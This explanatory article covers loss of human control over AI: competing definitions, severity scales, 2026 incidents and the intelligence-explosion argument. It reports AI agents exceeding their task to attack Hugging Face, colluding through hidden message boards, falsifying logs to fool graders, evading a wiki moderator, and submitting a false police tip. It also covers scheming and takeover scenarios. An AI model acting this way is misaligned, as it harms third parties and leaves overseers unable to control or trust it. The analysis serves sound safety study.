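# Loss of Human Control over AI: Whether It Is Near or Distant, and How Much Automation It Would Require

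## What losing control of AI means

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act in ways the people responsible for them do not intend, and that those people cannot readily correct or stop them. A mild case might be a program that works through someone's files for an afternoon because nobody can find which process to terminate. The most extreme case researchers discuss is human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all took it up later.

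An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer, code or the internet. If someone asks a chatbot why a website is slow, it lists likely causes. An agent can log in to the server, run tests, rewrite some of the code and restart the machine, and the person may see only the result.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Training shapes a model's goals, rather than developers writing them line by line, and it can go wrong in ways that stay hidden for a while. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

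Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge whether it is acceptable, and stop or correct it. Any one of these abilities can fail on its own. A manager may see everything an AI agent does but lack the expertise to judge it, or judge it correctly but have no way to step in. Overseers rely partly on readable reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

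Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems. Much of the dispute about timing concerns this work because it produces the next generation of systems that people have to oversee.

Losing control of AI generally requires both alignment and oversight to fail. A well-aligned system does little damage even when nobody is watching it, and people who watch a badly aligned system closely can correct it.

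### Definitions in reports and in law

Researchers and lawmakers have no agreed definition of loss of control, and the choice affects how near it looks.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases, in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and getting it back under control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, from January 2025, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and the new edition's glossary still does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the older wording left unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The new wording includes them.

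The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories must always consider four risks, including loss of control, which it defines as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not require the loss to be lasting. Read literally, it covers a model that cheats on a test to get a higher score, since its user has failed to direct it reliably. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic" risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market.

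The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) puts more weight on damage. The act lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report. Developers must also assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* summarises as the risk of a model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The act's list of dangerous capabilities includes a model's ability to "evade the control of its developer or user".

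If an agent copied itself to a rented server where nobody could find it, and then did nothing, it would still meet the Safety Report's test for loss of control, because nobody could regain control of it. It would also meet the European test. In California, the same agent might not count as a catastrophic risk if nobody could show that it was likely to hurt people or property.

Definitions also differ over how capable the AI has to be. Stix and colleagues found that some authors connect loss of control to systems more intelligent than humans, or to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Anyone who includes superintelligence in the definition has partly answered the question of timing before looking at any evidence.

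*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest of these definitions, with control meaning the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and no machine has to gain control, because disruption is enough. That seems too broad for most purposes, since many things besides AI keep people from reaching their goals. But the paper also points out, as the official definitions do not, that control always belongs to somebody, at some level. For example, an engineer can lose control of a program while the company keeps control of its business.

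### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the term by examining what people describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and kept the passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome and that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, and they could estimate the monetary cost of the damage for 12 of them.

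They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Economic cost stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale from 0 (one dollar) to 100 (550 trillion dollars):

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Every tenfold rise in cost adds a little under 7 points. Two thresholds cut the graph into three degrees.

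Deviation is the lowest level of loss of control and covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain. Its upper limit is $1.4 billion in damage, a score of 62. This limit comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that amount for inflation. Their example of deviation is a coding agent that deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

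Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one of them, "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.

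Loss of control in the strict sense is permanent and affects all of humanity. The remaining four scenarios fall into this category, and all of them end in human extinction.

The graph is less informative than it looks because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph cannot distinguish a terrible but brief event from a milder, permanent one. They acknowledge that the two measures are not always equivalent and invite others to find better ones.

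Stix and colleagues' treatment of the lowest degree, deviation, is more debatable. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion in damage, far above the threshold, and from this they infer that deviation is not really loss of control. That may accurately describe how researchers have used the phrase, but scenario writers tend to write about disasters, so the absence of small cases is not surprising. Control also depends on whether anyone can step in, which a dollar figure for damage does not measure. An agent that hid from its developer for a month and broke nothing would score near zero, even though oversight had failed completely. It makes more sense to count small cases as losses of control whenever the responsible people could not readily stop the system, and several incidents from the summer of 2026 have to be judged by that test. Stix and colleagues do allow that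 some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

### Sudden and gradual, deliberate and accidental

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes pathways ranging from rapid self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers, to much slower ones. A sudden loss might begin with what the evaluation organisation METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A gradual loss can happen without any AI system escaping, if people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. The Safety Report calls this "passive" loss of control and focuses mostly on "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine oversight.

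A gradual loss of control can end abruptly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", to describe how people might lose control of an advanced model. It can also be hard to say when control was lost, because the damage may appear long after the last chance to intervene.

Control could be lost quickly or slowly, whether or not an AI system intends it. Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into adversarial ones, where an AI system works against the people trying to control it, and accidental ones, caused by how systems and institutions fit together. An adversarial system might engage in what Apollo Research calls scheming, or covert action in pursuit of goals that differ from the developer's, and it could wait a long time before acting. An accidental loss could happen within minutes if many agents competed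 for the same resources faster than people could follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market, and planned escalation against an adversarial system, because it adapts.

Deliberate misuse differs from loss of control because a person still directs the AI. When a thief has an agent break into a bank, the agent is doing what the thief wants. The two problems overlap when someone deliberately releases an AI system from human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues include this among the ways control could fail.

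Loss of control is harder to distinguish from ordinary malfunction. OpenAI's agent Operator once made a purchase without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option and OpenAI had trained it to seek consent first. A person could deal with that malfunction by checking the order and not using the agent again. A malfunction becomes a loss of control when attempts to correct it fail. Stix and colleagues argue that plain errors could still cause a serious loss of control even if alignment were solved. The California legislature's findings, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), attribute catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions." They list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks but don't specify whether it results from malicious use or malfunction.

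### Three hard examples

Suppose an agent ignores an instruction and an engineer shuts it down four minutes later. Because the engineer could stop it, this would be a malfunction rather than a loss of control under both the definition at the head of this section and the Safety Report's. Read literally, the European Code might classify it differently, since the engineer could not "reliably direct" the agent. Four minutes is also a long time for software. If the agent needed only ten seconds to delete the customer records, the engineer still had control of the agent but stopped it too late to protect the records. Whether people can "readily" stop an agent depends on how fast it works and whether anyone is watching.

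Suppose a company's agents have started to cut corners in safety tests. The managers know this and could switch the agents off today, but they leave them running because a competitor would otherwise release its product first. Strictly speaking, the managers have not lost control, since they could still switch the agents off. Customers and neighbours who never had access to the switch may see it differently, and Chin and colleagues would say that both are right, because control always belongs to particular people. The managers can also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. If the company lets go of the staff who knew how to do the work by hand, switching the agents off becomes harder every year, until at some point the managers cannot do it. The Safety Report's phrase "extremely costly" covers that point. When the same process is repeated across many institutions, it is gradual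 disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on AI instead of on human work and consent.

In the final case, an agent helps its user defraud pensioners, as the user asked. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on whose intentions count. The agent is doing what its user wants and what its developer presumably forbade. It is outside the developer's control if the developer cannot withdraw it, which is usually true of open-weight models because anyone can download and keep their files. But the user still controls the agent and can call it off. This is misuse, and it would become loss of control only if the user told the agent to stop and it carried on. California's phrase "its developer or user" is ambiguous in such cases, since an agent can evade one of them while serving the other.

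### What "near or distant" leaves out

People who argue about whether loss of control is near or distant are often answering different questions. One is when AI systems will be able to escape human control, and another is when harm will occur. A third, which gets less attention, is when preparation has to start.

The capabilities that could lead to loss of control include hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to regain control. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but at levels too low to cause what they define as a severe loss of control. A less severe loss would require less capability. Their judgement also predates the incidents of summer 2026.

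An AI system capable of undermining human control will not necessarily cause harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, it must also have a propensity to use its capabilities against human control, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Access to a power grid or cloud computing offers far more opportunity than a customer service chat. Harm could therefore come years after the capability, or never. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control except a trigger. Two people who expect the same events could give dates a decade apart if one dates the danger from the start of that state and the other from the first disaster.

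Work on defences has to start early enough to finish before the harm occurs. If harm is fifteen years away and the defences take ten years to build, work has to start within five years. It is already two years late if harm is four years away and the defences take six. Lead times vary a good deal. Gruetzemacher thinks that governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas harsher measures against an adversarial system would need authorisation at the level of national security. Bengio and colleagues write that securing the supply chains and buildings that protect AI models from theft would probably take years.

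Starting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act before the evidence is in may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Still, someone who expects harm in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2029 could agree on what to do next year, because a distant date is a reason to wait only if preparation is quick.

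People disagree about when humans might lose control of AI. At one end of the debate, people expect it only after a singularity, an older and broader term for the result of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. By then machines could do almost everything, and these people fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes. At the other end, people think control could fail much sooner, inside the companies that now use AI to do AI research. They think this could happen well before AI is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and multiply themselves without human labour.

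## Small losses of control that have already happened

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other people's servers and websites in ways that neither company had intended. Nothing published about these events suggests damage near $1.4 billion, the upper limit of what Stix and colleagues call deviation, their lowest degree of loss of control, so all of them are minor by cost. Whether they were losses of control depends on whether the people responsible could readily have corrected or stopped the agents, which varies from case to case.

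### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a long technical report on it on 26 August 2026. The same day, METR published another long account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

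The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files, but it had no internet connection. It tried to get online through Artifactory, a store of software packages that many of OpenAI's agents shared. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed.

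On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test and saw the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The activity continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI then took it offline, closed the holes it had found and started again with an empty copy. Testing resumed on 7 July.

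ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text called the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products and ran the agents without the products' usual instructions or the second model that reviews risky actions. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

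Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR's Frontier Risk Report had found in May that agents often violate constraints on hard tasks, and these agents rarely gave up.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the new store through a route that OpenAI's repairs had not closed. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, took orders from coordinators and invented rules for vetoing one another's plans. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others.

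Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, notes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They held back from using it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would inspect their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed almost immediately. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

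On 10 July an agent came across valid login details for Hugging Face that were publicly visible online, and it shared them with the other agents on the message board. The next morning an agent got private data out of Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands there. About 700 agents joined in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Most were looking for information on how ExploitGym graded them, but the attack turned up little that helped.

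The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process stopped them but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It made the connection to its own agents only on 20 July, after further agents had set off an alert by breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. Soon after investigating the alert, OpenAI staff stopped the running tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model.

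This was a loss of control, though a short and recoverable one. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents quickly once they understood what was happening, but for twelve days they did not know the agents needed stopping. Their earlier correction had also failed. The message board was back a day after testing resumed, because the repairs had closed particular routes without making the agents less inclined to look for others. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

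The case meets the European definition, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models. It does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly. It also falls a little short of a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, although it did not know what they were doing.

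### What the agents' reasoning showed

The agents' reasoning, which METR could read, shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but carried on, explaining, "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

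The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, almost always to fool the automated grader and only rarely to fool people. The two reports are hard to reconcile on how well this worked. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. METR found altered outputs in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, though all the alterations were small tests and easy to spot. Judging by their wording, the two reports could be about different records, but METR also says it might have missed subtler changes.

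METR describes the weaknesses of its account at length. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR beforehand, and could redact non-public information from the published report. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have. The basic figures still seem solid. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) quotes OpenAI as accepting the count of 700.

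### Message boards on public wikis

On 4 September 2026, four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, revealed that OpenAI agents in training had also been leaving one another messages on public wikis, websites that anyone can edit. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents made test edits on 11 May and began posting lists of links on a dormant German developers' wiki on 24 May. A human moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, apparently because their research tasks had a time limit and sharing answers could save time.

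On 19 June some agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies under names that came last in the alphabet. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had stopped the agents, but there was another burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

The harm was small, and OpenAI could probably have controlled its agents whenever it chose to. But the moderator responsible for the wiki spent almost three weeks deleting pages while the agents kept adding more, so this was a loss of control for the wiki even if it wasn't one for the company. The backup copies are the closest any of these cases comes to agents resisting correction, though the agents seem to have been protecting their answers rather than themselves.

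OpenAI's silence made the case worse. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that the company said nothing about the wiki for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack, citing, among other evidence, that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses had viewed it just before the activity stopped. The visits are circumstantial evidence, but if Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI resumed testing in July knowing that its agents had built message boards in two places.

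The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and reported in October on agents it believes OpenAI operated. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) describes undisclosed edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), general readers could not see the edits, and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. These were deviations at most, and the foundation discovered them months afterwards.

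### Anthropic's cases

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had compromised three real organisations during hacking tests that it had believed were sealed off from the internet. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake, so the models reached the organisations without breaking out of the simulation.

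In October Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which found that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes two of the cases. In one, a model submitted forms on a government website that it should have left unsent. In the other, on 18 July, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On a page belonging to the Philadelphia police, Claude filled in a form saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

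Anthropic told the police about Claude's false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police put the delay at two months and called it unacceptable, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had gone to spam. Anthropic described the impact of all the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

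The false tip belongs at the bottom of the scale, and it may be better to call it a malfunction. Claude submitted one form and moved on, so there was nothing left to stop, and nobody had tried and failed to correct it. The delay is more worrying, because Anthropic took almost twelve weeks to find and report what its own model had done on a police website. An agent that was still active would have had all that time to continue.

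### How little the agents needed

None of these events required superhuman ability. The Hugging Face attack took skill, including finding software flaws that nobody had reported, but skilled human hackers also find such flaws. METR thinks the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability could not have, so their numbers probably mattered more than their individual ability. They also misjudged the test they were trying to cheat on. On the German wiki, the agents only had to edit a webpage, and in Philadelphia, Claude only had to fill in a form.

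The agents also did not need robots or an automated economy. They depended on people, who had built the data centres, kept them running and started every test. That dependence did not keep the agents under control, but it helps explain why OpenAI could end the matter so quickly once it knew. The claim that people can lose control of AI only after a singularity can therefore apply only to much larger losses than these. People who have studied these incidents disagree about whether a larger loss could happen under similar conditions.

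### The dispute over "rogue"

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disputes the many headlines that said OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". "It's not gone rogue," he says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." On this view, the incident was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had removed the safeguards, set tasks that nobody could solve, given its agents shared credentials and dismissed an alert.

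Good evidence supports this view. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and tools from its products, and the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold. Its review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Anthropic's hacking cases also began with a human mistake, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that no model had decided to break out. Anthropic writes that each case involved a single Claude, which never hid its actions and sometimes tried to stop the task. In nearly all the incidents, the agents were still pursuing a test score or their assigned task.

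Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's first announcement, when public accounts still described one or two agents. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, and the one on the review model shows only that the model would have flagged dangerous actions. Flagging them might not have stopped them, since staff let the test continue after an alarm went off on 27 June.

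These incidents can also be read as early forms of the failure people fear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The best evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's review of the research model's training, which found that the model probed systems outside its task more and more often over one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. The agents' attempts need an explanation beyond missing safeguards, which explain only why nothing stopped them.

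The wiki case also supports this, because those agents had harmless research tasks and nobody had asked them to hack anything. So does an experiment in which Anthropic edited the transcript of one hacking incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models with lowered guardrails had deceived a real person, whose approval they needed, during a task nobody had sanctioned. According to the broadcaster KRDO, the institute had not previously seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), researchers said that better security alone would not prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

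The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and there is little sign that they were trying to get anything from the people in charge, or even considered them much. "Rogue" is therefore a poor word for them if it suggests rebellion, but people can lose control of a system that isn't hostile to them. Weak security explains how the agents got as far as they did, and the training evidence explains why they tried at all, so a company that fixed only its security would still have agents looking for other gaps.

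The most important fact for judging how near a loss of control is may be that the agents rarely tried to hide from humans. At least 96 of METR's transcripts contain falsified records of an agent's actions, but these were crude tests aimed at an automated grader, and they left traces that investigators could find. Agents that put the same effort into deceiving investigators would be much harder to catch, and they might not need to be much more capable to do it.

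## The argument that a singularity would end human control

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it understood what they were doing. An older argument, dating back about sixty years, concerns AI systems so far beyond human ability that nobody could stop them. It is why many people connect loss of control with a singularity.

### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the central idea in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

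*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. The term caught on after a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, who drew on Good and warned of human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity in 2045 and was far more optimistic about it. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

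In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why such a machine might be dangerous even if nobody intended it to be. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine need not have decent aims. His instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on work by Steve Omohundro, holds that a few things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with very different goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

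### Five premises

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems come to do AI research.
2. Their improvements make further improvement faster.
3. This loop carries them far past human ability.
4. The resulting systems have goals that people did not intend.
5. Such systems can take power and keep it.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the argument for an intelligence explosion separately from the argument that power-seeking AI is dangerous. Either could be right without the other. An explosion might produce systems that do exactly what people tell them, and AI systems might gain a lot of power without an explosion if there were enough of them and they cooperated.

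### Whether AI will do AI research

This premise has better evidence than any of the others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on how much of the company's research and development work AI was doing while people supervised it only at a high level. The share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August. The simplest version of the argument assumes that AI does all of the work, but the remainder may be harder to automate.

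Full automation would add an enormous amount of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher one working day, so that computing power could do the work of 20 million researchers. They say this figure could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction.

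The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until they became more efficient.

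### When improvement speeds up

A large workforce makes progress fast, but an explosion requires progress to keep getting faster. Economists have a standard equation for this:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and R is the research effort put into improving it. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

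While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

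Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, about Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. If r is 1.2, β is 0.83 and each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, while if r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and each takes 19% more.

| Doubling of A | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
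| 2nd | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 10th | 2.1 | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| First ten together | 38 | 60 | 148 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take just over three years at r = 1.2 and more than twelve at r = 0.8. But after two doublings the two cases are less than two months apart, so people inside an AI company might not know for a year or more which one they were in.

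At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 55 months. This is the mathematical singularity, and it implies that the equation must stop being accurate before the 55 months are over.

Chan and colleagues average published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which imply a faster explosion. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks. A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months.

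Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, and the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses values for the whole economy that imply an r of about 0.3. It still arrives at more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in a decade, because it assumes that the number of AI researchers grows very fast regardless of r.

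### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, so researchers estimate it from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human effort behind it grew.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for the research group Epoch AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1, while the other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include 1.

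Forethought drew on Epoch AI's earlier central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. It allowed for improvements those figures miss, such as better tools built around a finished model, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

Counting papers is a crude measure of research effort because it leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields and barely reflects the work of people who train models inside companies. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If computing power counts for two thirds of the research input, total input grew at about 1.15.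 Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of total input gives an r just below 1.

These results leave the question open because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. They also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so some of the progress credited to human effort may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone.

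### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Harris explains in a summary of the paper that chip makers kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, doubling capacity about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

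That steep fall is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because the equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings of chip capacity, while an eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Forethought's own estimate for computing hardware is around 7. However, the effort in these figures includes laboratories and equipment as well as people, and AI software cannot multiply laboratories and equipment by running more copies of itself.

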